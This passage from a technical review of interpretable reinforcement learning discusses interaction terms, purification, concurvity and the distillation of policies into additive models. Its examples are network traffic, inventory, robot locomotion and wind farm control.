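A model with n inputs has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of inputs, so ten inputs give 45 pairs and 33 give 528. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, therefore add terms only for selected pairs. Their selection method, FAST, first fits the one-input curves and records the remaining errors. For each pair, it then splits each input's range in two, which gives four regions, and uses the average error in each region as the prediction there. It tries every position for the two splits and keeps the positions that reduce the squared error most. The pairs with the largest reductions get a full two-input term.

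In the alarm problem, let the target be 1 if exactly one alarm is on and 0 otherwise, with all four states equally common. The best additive model predicts 0.5 everywhere, so its errors are +0.5 when exactly one alarm is on and −0.5 in the other two states. One cut per alarm puts each state in its own quarter, and adding each quarter's average error to the prediction removes the error.

Lou and colleagues tested FAST on 10,000 points from a formula with ten inputs, in which 11 of the 45 pairs interact. The ten pairs it ranked highest all interact, but it ranked the eleventh interacting pair below one that doesn't. The whole procedure took about ten seconds, compared with almost a week for what was probably the most accurate method available. With 100 inputs, FAST needed a million points or more to produce a fairly good ranking. When inputs are correlated, it can also select a pair that doesn't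 interact, although that pair's term tends to shrink as training continues.

On ten real data sets, adding pair terms made additive models almost as accurate as random forests, which are large collections of decision trees. Pair terms lowered the error by an average of 16% when the target was a number and 19% when it was a category, compared with 17% and 21% for random forests. The benefit varied greatly between data sets. The error rate for recognising letters fell from 17.8% to 8.6%, but on a physics data set it fell only from 28.8% to 28.2%, and on a task based on controlling the ailerons of an F-16 aircraft the error fell from 0.57 to 0.55. Some of these models used 1,000 pairs, far too many for a person to inspect.

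FAST measures errors against known targets, but PPO has no correct actions to use as targets. An engineer could use the actions of a trained MLP instead, which would make the result a form of distillation. The method of Kishimoto and colleagues does not need these targets because it selects the inputs to its two-input networks during training, just as it does for its one-input curves.

Researchers usually display a pair term as a heat map, with one input on each axis and colour showing the term's value. To find the effect of changing one input, the operator has to read its curve and every heat map that includes it, at the current values of the other inputs. If a ten-input policy has a term for every pair, the operator has to read one curve and nine heat maps. Each pair term also needs its own line in a list of contributions.

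### Moving effects between terms

A heat map can be misleading even if the model is correct. Suppose we add 1 to the pair term for queue and speed wherever the queue is long, and subtract 1 from the curve for the queue there. The score stays the same in every state, but both plots change. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from a model of Californian house prices, whose original heat map of latitude and longitude placed the most expensive homes in the Pacific Ocean.

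Functional ANOVA, a standard way of splitting a function into parts, makes the split unique by requiring every row and every column of a pair term to average zero. The one-input terms then account for as much of the variation as possible. A procedure that Lengerich and colleagues call purification meets this requirement by moving the average of each row and column from the pair term into the one-input terms, then moving the averages of those terms into the constant.

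The table of waits is small enough to purify by hand. Assume that the four states are equally common and that all the values start in the pair term. The row for one job, (2, 1), averages 1.5, and the row for five jobs, (6, 3), averages 4.5. Moving these averages into the queue term leaves (0.5, −0.5) and (1.5, −1.5). The columns now average 1 and −1, which move into the speed term and leave (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). The queue term still averages 3, and this becomes the constant. The result is:

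| State | Constant | Queue | Speed | Pair | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 job, speed 1 | 3 | −1.5 | +1 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 1 job, speed 2 | 3 | −1.5 | −1 | +0.5 | 1 |
| 5 jobs, speed 1 | 3 | +1.5 | +1 | +0.5 | 6 |
| 5 jobs, speed 2 | 3 | +1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 3 |

The pair term has a magnitude of 0.5, a quarter of that of the −2 from the four-state test, so the best additive approximation is wrong by half a second in each state. The pair term accounts for only 7% of the variance of the wait.

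Purification can also show that two rules are more alike than they seem. Lengerich and colleagues purify "both are on" and "either is on" and find interactions of equal size and opposite sign. The rest of each rule consists of one-input terms and a constant.

The split depends on how common each state is. Suppose a good dispatcher rarely lets a long queue build up at a slow server, so this state makes up 10% of its log and each of the other three makes up 30%. With weighted averages, the pair term becomes +1 in the rare state and plus or minus 0.33 in the others. The effect of having five jobs instead of one falls from 3 seconds to 2.67, although the waits haven't changed. An operator comparing the purified curves of two policies should therefore use the same states for both.

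Lengerich and colleagues trained boosted-tree models to imitate COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Before purification, many one-input effects in one of these models had the opposite sign to those in models designed to fit one-input terms first. Purification made the effects much more consistent across the models.

### Sums of rules

A model can also add up rules instead of separate terms for each input. *Self-Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Rule Ensembles* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) estimates the return from each action with a weighted sum of if-then rules, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. A rule adds its weight only when all its conditions hold, so its contribution is exact. But a rule can combine several inputs, so the model does not give each input its own contribution.

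Two rules are enough for the alarm problem. One adds a point to the score for calling the technician if the first alarm is on and the second is off, and the other adds one in the reverse case. If every rule had only one condition, the model would be additive in its inputs, with step-shaped curves.

The training algorithm adds rules one at a time and refits all the weights after each addition. Later it repeatedly removes the rule with the smallest weight and searches for a better one. In Mountain Car, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. One learned rule adds 5.6 to the estimate for coasting if the car is far enough to the left and already moving right fast enough. An additive score could not limit this bonus to states that meet both conditions.

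Individual rules are easy to read, but several can apply at once. In blackjack, one rule adds 0.349 to the estimate for taking no more cards if the player has at least 20 points. Another subtracts 0.538 from it if the player has 20 or fewer and the dealer's card is 9 or higher. With 20 points against a 10, both rules apply and together subtract 0.189. But if the player has no ace that can count as 11, a third rule subtracts 0.769 from the estimate for taking another card. A negative total for one action therefore doesn't show that the policy prefers the other. The operator has to compare the totals for both actions, as with any policy that scores its actions separately.

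Yang and colleagues compared agents using ten rules per action with several standard methods on seven small tasks. A Q-table stores a separate estimate for every state and action, while DQN computes the estimates with a neural network. The table below shows each method's average rewards over ten runs, where higher is better.

| Task | Rules | Q-table | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | −147.7 | −149.0 | −147.5 | −150.4 |
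| Cliff Walking | −13.0 | −13.0 | −13.0 | −101.3 |
| Taxi | −21.5 | 10.6 | 3.3 | −64.1 |
| Blackjack | 0.464 | 0.464 | 0.464 | 0.455 |
| Postman, 4×4 grid | 34.3 | 34.8 | 23.0 | 24.5 |
| Postman, 5×5 grid | 32.5 | 35.8 | 33.8 | −58.1 |
| Postman, 7×7 grid | 28.6 | 28.2 | 27.3 | −91.6 |

The rules outscore every other method only on the largest Postman grid, where their lead is smaller than the spread between runs, and they score far below the Q-table and DQN in Taxi. Yang and colleagues still write that the rules match or exceed the other methods, and they attribute the Taxi result to the fixed number of rules. PPO scored very low on some simple tasks, so it might have done better with better settings.

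In Mountain Car, Yang and colleagues tried between 5 and 50 rules per action and found that more rules did not always help. Policies with 50 rules per action had the highest success rate, but those with 10 had the best average reward, perhaps because the larger policy wasted movements on the way to the goal. Fifty rules for each of three actions would also be much harder to read than two curves per action.

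In *Neural+Symbolic Approaches for Interpretable Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, the same researchers (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) later used rules only for the actor and a neural network for the critic, as in the traffic agent. They again claim to match or exceed standard methods on seven tasks, and this time the comparison includes other symbolic methods. The Taxi result is a reason to check that claim task by task.

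## When inputs move together

Even when an additive score suits the task, it may have more than one possible explanation, because different sets of curves can add up to the same score. Whether this happens depends on which states can occur.

### Comparing states that differ in one input

Suppose two additive models give the same score in every state:

b + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ) = c + g₁(x₁) + … + gₙ(xₙ)

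Suppose also that the inputs can vary freely, so that every combination of their values can occur. Take a state with x₁ = 5 and another with x₁ = 2 and all other inputs unchanged, and subtract the second equation from the first. Every term that does not involve x₁ cancels, which leaves

f₁(5) − f₁(2) = g₁(5) − g₁(2)

The same is true for any two values of x₁, so f₁ and g₁ can differ only by a constant. The same argument works for every other input. Centring fixes the constants, so the contributions are unique. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (Di Cecco, 2026), which turns the four-state test for interactions into a training penalty, notes the same condition and warns that correlated inputs may violate it.

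The proof relies on pairs of states that differ in only one input. A chain of such pairs can also connect 2 to 5, so not every combination has to occur. But if a change in one input always comes with a change in another, the subtraction never isolates a single curve.

Suppose the dispatcher always has exactly ten jobs in its two queues, because a new job starts only when an old one finishes. Then qB = 10 − qA, and these three formulas give the same score in every state that can occur:

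0.4(qB − qA) = 4 − 0.8qA = 0.8qB − 4

In state (7, 3) the score is −1.6. Relative to (5, 5), each queue contributes −0.8 under the first formula. Queue A contributes the whole −1.6 under the second, and queue B does under the third. The dispatcher makes the same choice under all three formulas, but the operator gets a different explanation from each.

### Concurvity

Statisticians call this problem concurvity. It occurs when a sum of functions of the other inputs can nearly reproduce some function of one input. Zhang, Martinelli and John write the condition as

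h₁(x₁) ≈ h₂(x₂) + … + hₙ(xₙ)

Concurvity means that, in the states that occur, a non-constant function h₁ of the first input nearly equals the sum of functions h₂ to hₙ of the other inputs. Adding a multiple of h₁ to the first curve and subtracting the same multiple of h₂ to hₙ from the others then barely changes the score. In the dispatcher with ten jobs, h₁ is qA and h₂ is 10 − qB, and the two are exactly equal. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) states as a proposition that the terms of an additive model are not identifiable under concurvity. More data from the same kind of states would not make them identifiable.

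Checking the correlations between inputs is not enough to rule out overlap, because one input can determine another without being correlated with it. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which x₁ follows a normal distribution around zero and x₂ is its absolute value. They are uncorrelated because x₂ is just as large for negative values of x₁ as for positive ones. Yet the curve |x₁| reproduces x₂ exactly, so a model can use either input to predict x₂. More flexible curves allow more such substitutions, and the curves of neural additive models are very flexible.

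### The load inputs of the traffic agent

Singh and colleagues' agent has ten inputs: the total demand, its change during the last step, and the demand, delay, loss and utilisation of each link. In their notation, d is delay and l is loss. The worked example of the loss-reward equation therefore needs correcting, because its dᵢ of 0.05 is the Internet link's delay in seconds (50 milliseconds), not a loss of 5%. Similarly, Δλ is the change in total demand over time.

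The agent receives each demand as a fraction of capacity, so total demand λ is relative to 21 Mbps, MPLS demand λₘ to 6 Mbps and Internet demand λᵢ to 15 Mbps. If total demand is the sum of the demand on the two links, then

λ = (6λₘ + 15λᵢ)/21

and no two states can differ only in λ. The consequences worked out here follow from the paper's definitions and are not findings of Singh and colleagues, who do not discuss this relation.

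The equation they extracted for the throughput-utility reward contains the load terms −λ/5 − 2λᵢ/5. Replacing λ with the formula above removes total demand and gives −0.057λₘ − 0.543λᵢ. Using the same formula to replace λᵢ instead gives −0.76λ + 0.16λₘ, which no longer includes Internet demand.

Suppose both links normally carry demand equal to half their capacity. Now MPLS demand falls to 25% and Internet demand rises to 95%, which raises total demand from 50% to 75%. The contributions are:

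| Load terms | Total demand | MPLS demand | Internet demand | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −λ/5 − 2λᵢ/5 | −0.05 | 0 | −0.18 | −0.23 |
| −0.057λₘ − 0.543λᵢ | 0 | +0.01 | −0.24 | −0.23 |
| −0.76λ + 0.16λₘ | −0.19 | −0.04 | 0 | −0.23 |

The action is the same in all three rows, but the main reason for it is Internet demand in the first two and total demand in the third, and the contribution of MPLS demand changes sign. So an operator can't conclude that MPLS demand is irrelevant just because the extracted equation has no term for it. The loss-reward equation has the same ambiguity, because its term −2λᵢ/5 equals −0.56λ + 0.16λₘ.

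However, if the demands on the two links vary freely, only a straight-line part of the curve for λ can move to the other curves. The square of λ, for example, contains the product λₘλᵢ, which no sum of a curve for λₘ and a curve for λᵢ can reproduce, and the same is true of any other bend. An operator can therefore rely on a bend in the curve for total demand, but the curve's overall slope may be an arbitrary result of training.

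### What one policy computes and what others might

An operator can find out exactly what the trained policy computes by reading its curves. However, the load inputs show that another policy that performs equally well might have different curves, and therefore a different explanation for its actions.

The answer to the first question is useful even when inputs are tied. Suppose the total demand measurement fails in the state above and reads 0 instead of 0.75. The score would rise by 0.15 with the load terms in the extracted equation, stay the same with the second set of terms, and rise by 0.57 with the third. The curves therefore show how this particular policy would react to the fault, although all three versions act identically while the measurements are correct.

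But an engineer who concludes from the equation that total demand matters for balancing this network is making a claim about the task. To support it, they need to know whether other good policies also depend on total demand.

*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) looked for such differences in a simulated taxi that has to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. The researchers trained 100 ordinary neural networks, starting from different random weights, to imitate the same optimal policy. Using a model checker, a program that works out every state a policy can reach and how likely each one is, they found that 82 of the networks behaved identically. They then ranked each network's ten inputs by how strongly a small change in each affected the output. The rankings varied among the 82 networks, but only modestly in the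 published examples. Fuel, for instance, is second for some networks and third for others.

The networks also stopped behaving alike when the task became longer. Five networks that always completed five jobs completed seven with probabilities of 100%, 94%, 18%, 0% and 0%. None of these networks was additive. If they had been, an engineer could have compared their fuel curves directly, but would still have needed several trained policies to notice that the curves differed.

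The Rashomon effect is the existence of many good models with different explanations. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) traces the term in machine learning to the statistician Leo Breiman, who used it in 2001. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

### How control creates ties

In reinforcement learning, the agent's own actions make its inputs move together. When the traffic agent sends more flows to the Internet link, that link's demand, utilisation and delay all tend to rise. While the link has spare capacity, its utilisation is roughly the agent's traffic plus the background traffic. If the background traffic were constant, demand would almost determine utilisation.

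Background traffic in the simulation ranges from 5 to 8 Mbps, or 33% to 53% of the Internet link's capacity. Utilisation can therefore vary by about 20 percentage points independently of demand, and training has to rely mainly on this variation to separate their effects. Singh and colleagues describe background traffic only on the Internet link, so demand and utilisation probably move together more closely on the MPLS link.

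A good policy can make its inputs more strongly correlated. If the dispatcher keeps its two queues almost equal, adding 0.1qA to one curve and subtracting 0.1qB from the other hardly changes the score. But if a burst of long jobs leaves the queues at 7 and 2, the same adjustment changes the score by 0.5. The original and adjusted curves are therefore hardest to tell apart during normal operation, and their scores differ most when the dispatcher has an imbalance to correct. Random actions during PPO training produce some unbalanced states, but these become rarer as the policy improves.

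The curves are also uncertain at values that rarely occur. Di Cecco fitted additive models to Californian house prices with four methods, including a NAM and boosted trees, and compared their centred curves. The curves agreed closely where data were plentiful and diverged at extreme values. An agent rarely sees values that its own behaviour avoids, such as a queue of 30 jobs, so the curve at those values may reflect the type of network more than anything the agent learned.

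Agreement between methods is weaker evidence that their curves are right when inputs are correlated. In the housing data, the average numbers of rooms and bedrooms have a correlation above 0.8. Di Cecco suggests that the methods may agree partly because they all favour smooth shapes, rather than because the data determine the curves. The same caution applies to training ten actors with the same software, since the actors could all divide the credit between inputs in the same arbitrary way.

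An unusual combination of common values can also cause problems. Long delays and low demand may each have occurred often in training, but never together. If a fault causes long delays at low demand, the score depends on how training happened to divide the credit between the two inputs.

### Similar errors with different inputs

To show how concurvity affects explanations, Zhang, Martinelli and John used artificial data with seven inputs and a known formula for the target:

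Y = 2X₁² + X₅³ + 2 sin(X₆) + noise

Y depends directly on only three inputs, but one of them, X₅, is the square of X₃ plus a little noise, so a model can use X₃⁶ in place of X₅³. NAMs were trained on different sets of inputs, and their root-mean-square error was measured on new data. The noise in Y has a standard deviation of 0.5, so even a perfect model would have an error of about 0.5.

| Inputs | Error, mean ± standard deviation over 5 runs |
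|---|---|
| All seven | 0.521 ± 0.010 |
| X₁, X₅ and X₆ | 0.528 ± 0.012 |
| X₁, X₃ and X₆ | 0.539 ± 0.009 |

The correct set does slightly better than the one with X₃, but the gap is about as large as the variation between runs. Someone who saw only the last model would conclude that X₃ influences Y. This is partly right, because X₃ affects Y through X₅, but the conclusion would mislead anyone who planned to change X₅ directly.

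Siems and colleagues trained NAMs with all seven inputs on data from the same formula. In the best of these models, X₄ and X₂ had higher importance scores than X₅, even though Y does not depend directly on X₄ or X₂. An importance ranking of the inputs to a traffic policy could be wrong in the same way.

### Penalising correlated terms

Siems and colleagues propose adding a penalty to the training objective that discourages terms from rising and falling together or cancelling each other out:

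penalty = average over all pairs of inputs of | correlation between fᵢ(xᵢ) and fⱼ(xⱼ) |

The penalty is 0 if no two terms are correlated and 1 if every pair is perfectly correlated. An adjustable weight determines how much accuracy can be lost to reduce the penalty. With only ten inputs, the penalty adds little computation.

Uncorrelated terms cannot cancel each other out. If several centred terms added up to zero in every state, then multiplying their sum by any one of them and averaging over the states would also give zero. The products with the other terms average zero because the terms are uncorrelated, so that one term's average square must also be zero, which is possible only if the term is flat.

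On the Californian housing data, the penalty reduced the average correlation from about 0.2 to 0.05, while the prediction error rose from 0.59 to 0.66. To see the effect on explanations, Siems and colleagues trained 60 networks with the penalty and 60 without. The terms for households and population were small with the penalty, whereas without it they were large and mostly cancelled each other out. The penalty also made importance scores vary less between runs, and the curve for median income, which is largely uncorrelated with the other inputs, stayed almost the same.

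The penalty often keeps one of two related inputs and suppresses the other. When x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9 and only x₁ affected the target, the networks usually kept x₁. When the two inputs were identical, the networks kept either one, depending on the starting weights. The resulting explanation is simpler, but the suppressed input may still carry information.

Zhang, Martinelli and John object that terms can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. They tested the penalty on a function of two inputs with a correlation of 0.9:

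f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, x₂) − 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂

As they increased the weight of the penalty, the correlation between the learned terms fell, but a nonlinear relationship remained. This function contains an interaction, so no additive model can fit it exactly. But the problem can also occur when the correct score is additive. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal, take the values −7, −1, 1 and 7 equally often, and the correct score is their common value:

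| Value of both inputs | f₁ | f₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7 | −1 | −6 | −7 |
| −1 | −3 | 2 | −1 |
| 1 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 | 6 | 1 | 7 |

The two terms have a correlation of exactly zero, so the penalty is zero, yet both curves are misleading. The score rises steadily with the input, but f₁ falls and then rises, while f₂ rises and then falls. Siems and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of nonlinear relationship remained in their own test with identical inputs.

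Zhang, Martinelli and John suggest replacing the correlation with a measure such as the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which also detects nonlinear dependence. This would penalise the curves in the table. But if two inputs were identical, the data would still provide no basis for choosing between them during training.

Using the penalty with PPO would raise another difficulty. Siems and colleagues note that the penalty becomes more accurate with larger batches, but the traffic agent collects only 50 steps per batch. Even if those states were independent, unrelated terms would show an average absolute correlation of about 0.11 by chance. Successive states of a network resemble each other, so the actual average would probably be higher. Larger batches would help, but the correlations would still change whenever the policy changed the states it visits.

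### Other remedies and their use on policies

The simplest remedy is to drop an input. If total demand is exactly the sum of the two link demands, removing it before training loses no information and makes the slopes of the remaining load curves easier to interpret. However, it slightly limits what an additive policy can express, because a nonlinear curve for total demand can capture an interaction between the two link demands that separate curves for them cannot. If an input is only partly determined by the others, dropping it also loses information.

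Selection algorithms can look for a small set of inputs with little overlap, but several sets may work equally well. Zhang, Martinelli and John therefore leave the final choice to experts in the field. A network engineer might keep the most reliable measurement, or the one that staff can act on.

Training can also consistently favour one solution. For example, the cosine-wave model of Zhang, Barr and Paisley is trained in a way that favours small weights. In an ordinary prediction task with two identical inputs and the same settings for both, it would divide the effect equally between them. The explanation would then be the same in every run, but only because the training favours small weights.

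Bayesian NAMs put a band of uncertainty around each curve. Bouchiat and colleagues proposed one in 2024 that, according to Zhang, Martinelli and John, treats the uncertainty of each input's network separately. If the bands around the curves for total demand and Internet demand were wide, the operator would know not to rely on either curve. But the operator couldn't tell from the bands that the sum of the two terms may be well determined even though the split between them isn't.

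An operator can also use the sum of the contributions from inputs that move together. In the traffic example, the load inputs contribute a total of −0.23 whichever form the equation takes. Reporting only this total loses some detail but avoids a distinction that the data cannot support.

Zhang, Martinelli and John think the best compromise at present is to show experts a set of models that perform almost equally well, instead of just one. If Internet demand lowers the score in every good policy, the operator can be more confident that this reflects the task. If the sign of the effect varies between policies, the operator should treat the explanation as specific to the deployed policy. The set must be diverse enough to include the alternatives, and training the same network with new random seeds may not provide enough diversity.

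Few of these remedies have been applied to reinforcement learning policies. Singh and colleagues dropped inputs with negligible contributions when they extracted their equations, but they did not check whether the inputs moved together. Experiments with the concurvity penalty used tabular and time-series data, and Gross and colleagues compared many near-equal policies that were not additive. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Neural Additive Models for Inventory Management* (Siems, Schambach and colleagues, 2023) is the nearest attempt with additive policies. It trained a stock-ordering policy 20 times and reported how much the importance of each of the 33 inputs varied. It did not use the concurvity penalty, and it published curves from only one of the 20 policies, so readers cannot tell whether the other 19 had similar curves.

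## Evidence from inventory, robots, wind farms and games

To obtain an additive policy, engineers can either build the agent around an additive model and learn its curves through reinforcement learning, as Singh and colleagues did for network traffic, or train an ordinary network and then distil it by fitting an additive model to its actions. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) describes these as the two prevailing methods in explainable reinforcement learning.

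Fitting an additive model to a good policy and training one directly for reward can produce different policies, because the closest fit does not always earn the most reward. In the two-alarm problem, where the agent should call a technician only if exactly one alarm is on, the closest additive fit is a useless 0.5 in every state. An additive model trained for reward could learn to call whenever at least one alarm is on, which is right in three of the four states.

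### An inventory policy trained directly

In 2023 Siems and colleagues used PPO to train a NAM that orders stock for a simulated supply chain. The chain has three stages: a retailer, its supplier, and that supplier's supplier, which can draw on an unlimited source. Customers order an average of 20 units per step from the retailer. Deliveries take time, and orders that a stage can't fill immediately go into a backlog and earn less when filled.

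At each step the agent receives the three current stock levels and the three orders from each of the last ten steps, 33 inputs in all, and chooses three new order quantities. The policy therefore has 99 curves. The reward is the revenue from customers minus the inventory costs of all three stages.

Siems and colleagues removed the discount on later rewards because it made the immediate cost of ordering outweigh the later revenue, which led the agents to learn degenerate policies. They also used a smoother activation because training was unstable with ReLU units and with the steep units that Agarwal and colleagues had designed for NAMs.

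They compared the NAM with an MLP actor, using the same kind of critic for both. They trained each with 20 random seeds and ran every resulting policy 50 times for 60 steps. The interquartile mean score, which averages the middle half of the 1,000 results, was 793 for the NAM (confidence interval 780 to 805) and 730 for the MLP (709 to 750). They tried only 30 combinations of training settings, so better settings might have narrowed the gap. Still, the result agrees with the load balancing result, where the additive actor also matched the MLP.

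The importance scores make sense for a supply chain. The retailer's orders depended mostly on its own stock and its supplier's stock, which limits how much the retailer can receive. The top stage's orders depended on past orders and hardly at all on stock levels, probably because past orders show how many goods are already on the way. The middle stage is odder, since its own stock mattered much less than the stock of the stages on either side.

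Siems and colleagues also plotted three curves for the retailer's order, all from one trained policy. A large order in the previous step raised the next one, though the effect levelled off, while a large order seven steps back lowered it. They suspect that a large recent order signals a backlog and that reducing the next order after a large older one helps prevent overstocking. The plots leave out the stock levels, although these were the most important inputs for the retailer's order.

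The researchers shaded the background of each curve by how often the agent had encountered each value. Orders were mostly between 0 and 15 and occasionally reached 60, so a supply chain manager can see from the shading that the curve at 50 is based on little experience. But the shading covers one input at a time, so it can't show that two common values have never occurred together.

The curves also did not reveal the agent's strategy over time. Rewards rose and fell in a cycle as stocks ran down and the agent replenished them. This resembles a classic rule that reorders whenever stock falls below a threshold. Siems and colleagues could split any single order exactly into 33 contributions, but they could not tell whether the policy followed thresholds, a schedule or something else.

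### Longer episodes and demand shocks

The NAM did much worse when Siems and colleagues ran the same policies for up to 420 steps instead of the 60 used in training. The MLP stayed profitable, while the NAM eventually made losses. The researchers speculate that a stable policy may need interactions between inputs.

Some good ordering rules need no interaction between inputs. A retailer that wants 100 units in stock or in transit orders 100 minus its stock minus the goods in transit, or nothing if the result is negative. This rule is an additive score with a clamp. But if the retailer should also order no more than its supplier holds, it has to order the smaller of its need and the supplier's stock. If each of these can be 10 or 40, the four-state test gives 40 − 10 − 10 + 10 = 30, so this rule contains an interaction.

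Another possible cause is that, over 420 steps, stocks drift to levels that never occurred within 60 steps, and training did little to determine the curves at those levels. Adding pair terms, which Siems and colleagues planned to study, and repeating the long runs would help distinguish the two explanations.

Another test added a sudden jump in demand halfway through a run. The extra demand then faded by a fifth at each step. A shock of strength 1 starts at 20 extra units and adds about 100 in total. The last two columns of the table are for policies trained with shocks of strength 1.

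| Shock strength | NAM | MLP | NAM trained with shocks | MLP trained with shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 793 | 730 | 321 | 606 |
| 0.5 | 804 | 718 | 237 | 557 |
| 1 | 727 | 630 | 117 | 452 |
| 2 | 490 | 388 | −140 | 203 |
| 4 | −27 | −126 | −661 | −320 |

Without shock training, the NAM scored higher than the MLP at every shock strength. Training with shocks made both policies worse, even against the shocks they had trained on, although it should have made them more robust. The NAM's score dropped far more, from 727 to 117 at strength 1, while the MLP's fell from 630 to 452.

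These last results come from only five seeds, and Siems and colleagues call them surprising but don't explain them. The settings they had tuned for steady demand may have suited the harder task badly. An engineer who relied on the 60-step comparison would have chosen the NAM and lost money with it in a longer run.

### Why imitation errors compound

In distillation, the additive model doesn't have to learn by trial and error, so it can be an EBM, whose decision trees PPO cannot train. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, records the states the trained network visits and the actions it takes there, then fits the additive model to these pairs as in any prediction task.

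The imitator's own actions affect which states it meets next. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) that a single mistake can take the imitator to states unlike any in the expert's record, where further mistakes are likely. For example, a good dispatcher keeps its queues nearly equal, so its log contains states such as (3, 3) and (4, 3). If its clone lets the queues reach (7, 2), the log contains no example of how to recover.

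Suppose the imitator makes a first mistake with probability 0.001 per step and every later step then goes wrong too. The expected number of bad steps is 4.9 in a run of 100 steps and 18.8 in a run of 200, almost four times as many. If the imitator recovered at once from every mistake, the figures would be 0.1 and 0.2. *Curriculum-Based Neighborhood Sampling For Sequence Prediction* (2018) cites the general result, a bound on the extra loss from cloning that grows with the square of the number of steps.

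Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's answer is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. As *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018) describes it, the imitator first trains on examples from the expert. It then runs by itself, and the expert labels the states it reaches with the actions the expert would have taken. The imitator trains again on the old and new examples together, and the loop repeats, which teaches the imitator to recover from its own errors.

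DAgger should also reduce the ambiguity when inputs are correlated, because the expert's answer in state (7, 2) rules out some of the curves that fit equally well in balanced states. An additive imitator trained on states like (7, 2) may have more trustworthy curves as well as a better policy.

Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli note in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) that the method needs an expert who is always available. This is hard for a human but easy for a trained neural network, which can label a state in a fraction of a second. A simulator is usually the harder requirement, and it is needed because few operators would let a half-trained imitator run a real system to find its mistakes.

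### Additive models that walk

Acero and Li (2024), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Policies for Interpretable Robot Locomotion*, trained a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, to walk with four gaits. They trained one neural network per gait with PPO, using about 205 hours of simulated experience for each. They then used a variant of DAgger to distill each network into three kinds of model: ordinary boosted trees, EBMs and symbolic formulas. Distillation took 10 minutes of simulated walking per gait.

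Acero and Li modify DAgger so that the expert gradually hands control of the robot to the imitator while collecting examples. The expert controls every step in the first four episodes, every second step in the next four, then every third, and so on down to every eighth, with the imitator controlling the rest. The expert labels every state, whoever is in control. Without this gradual handover the gaits were unstable, although Acero and Li think many more episodes might also have solved the problem.

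The table shows R², the share of the variation in the expert's actions that each imitator reproduced on new examples.

| Gait | Boosted trees | EBM | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.971 | 0.979 | 0.681 |
| Trot | 0.986 | 0.991 | 0.733 |
| Pace | 0.975 | 0.982 | 0.733 |
| Bound | 0.954 | 0.964 | 0.656 |

When the imitators controlled the robot on their own, the EBMs and boosted trees kept it moving for whole episodes. The EBMs earned more reward than the expert in three gaits, by 2% for pacing, 3% for trotting and nearly 7% for bounding, mostly because they followed the commanded speeds more closely. The formulas failed after a couple of strides, and with up to 90 terms they were not easy to read either.

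The EBMs include two-input terms, so the policies aren't strictly additive. One heat map shows how a term for the front left hip during a trot depends on the previous command to the hind right thigh and that joint's position. Acero and Li compare the pattern to a signed "exclusive or". The term is positive when the command is positive and the position negative, negative in the opposite case, and near zero otherwise.

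At this coarse level, the heat map shows no interaction, although the comparison makes its pattern sound like the two-alarm rule, which no additive score can express. With values of +1, −1, 0 and 0 in the four cases, the four-state test gives 0 − 1 + 1 + 0 = 0, so two one-input curves can reproduce the pattern exactly. One adds 0.5 for a positive command and subtracts 0.5 for a negative one, and the other does the reverse for the position. Their sum is something like the gap between where the joint should be and where it is. The heat map's finer detail may still contain an interaction. Purification, which moves any effects that single-input curves can express into those curves, would show how much of the heat map remains.

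Acero and Li also found that the most important inputs of the EBMs differed from those of the boosted trees, although both imitated the same expert almost perfectly. Part of the difference may come from measuring importance differently for the two types of model. Previous commands and joint positions are also correlated during a steady gait, so different models can attribute the same output to different inputs. The EBMs' curves are therefore weak evidence about how the network they replaced uses its inputs.

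### A wind farm and its experts

*Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2026) distilled a controller for Norther, a 370-megawatt offshore wind farm in Belgium. A wind farm sells its expected output a day ahead, and the grid operator settles any deviation every 15 minutes at a price that depends on the state of the grid. When the grid has too much power, the price can turn negative, and a farm that produces less than it sold then earns money. The price is known only after the 15 minutes end.

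Each minute, the controller sets how far the farm's output should deviate from the schedule. Its five inputs are the latest price estimate, a forecast of the grid's imbalance, the farm's accumulated deviation in the current period, the estimated error in its power forecast, and the minute. The controller imitates an expert, a neural network trained with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that encourages exploration by rewarding varied actions.

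A full EBM of this network has five curves and ten heat maps, one for every pair of inputs. Besides transparency, Bruninx and colleagues require that a market expert be able to justify each effect to the farm's operator and the grid operator. In the full model, for instance, an accumulated surplus raised output further. That makes sense if the controller's own actions caused the deviation, because it is then continuing its strategy. If a wrong wind forecast caused it, the controller would keep raising output whether or not the grid needed it. The researchers therefore replaced this curve with a heat map of accumulated deviation and forecast error, so that the effect applies only while the farm is holding back output.

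After such changes, the model had one curve, for the price estimate, and six heat maps. It had fewer terms than the full model but was less additive. The price estimate also appeared in three of the heat maps, so the model gave no single contribution for it. Bruninx and colleagues use seven terms to explain one of the controller's decisions, a cut in output of 35.2 megawatts, and most of these terms describe two conditions together.

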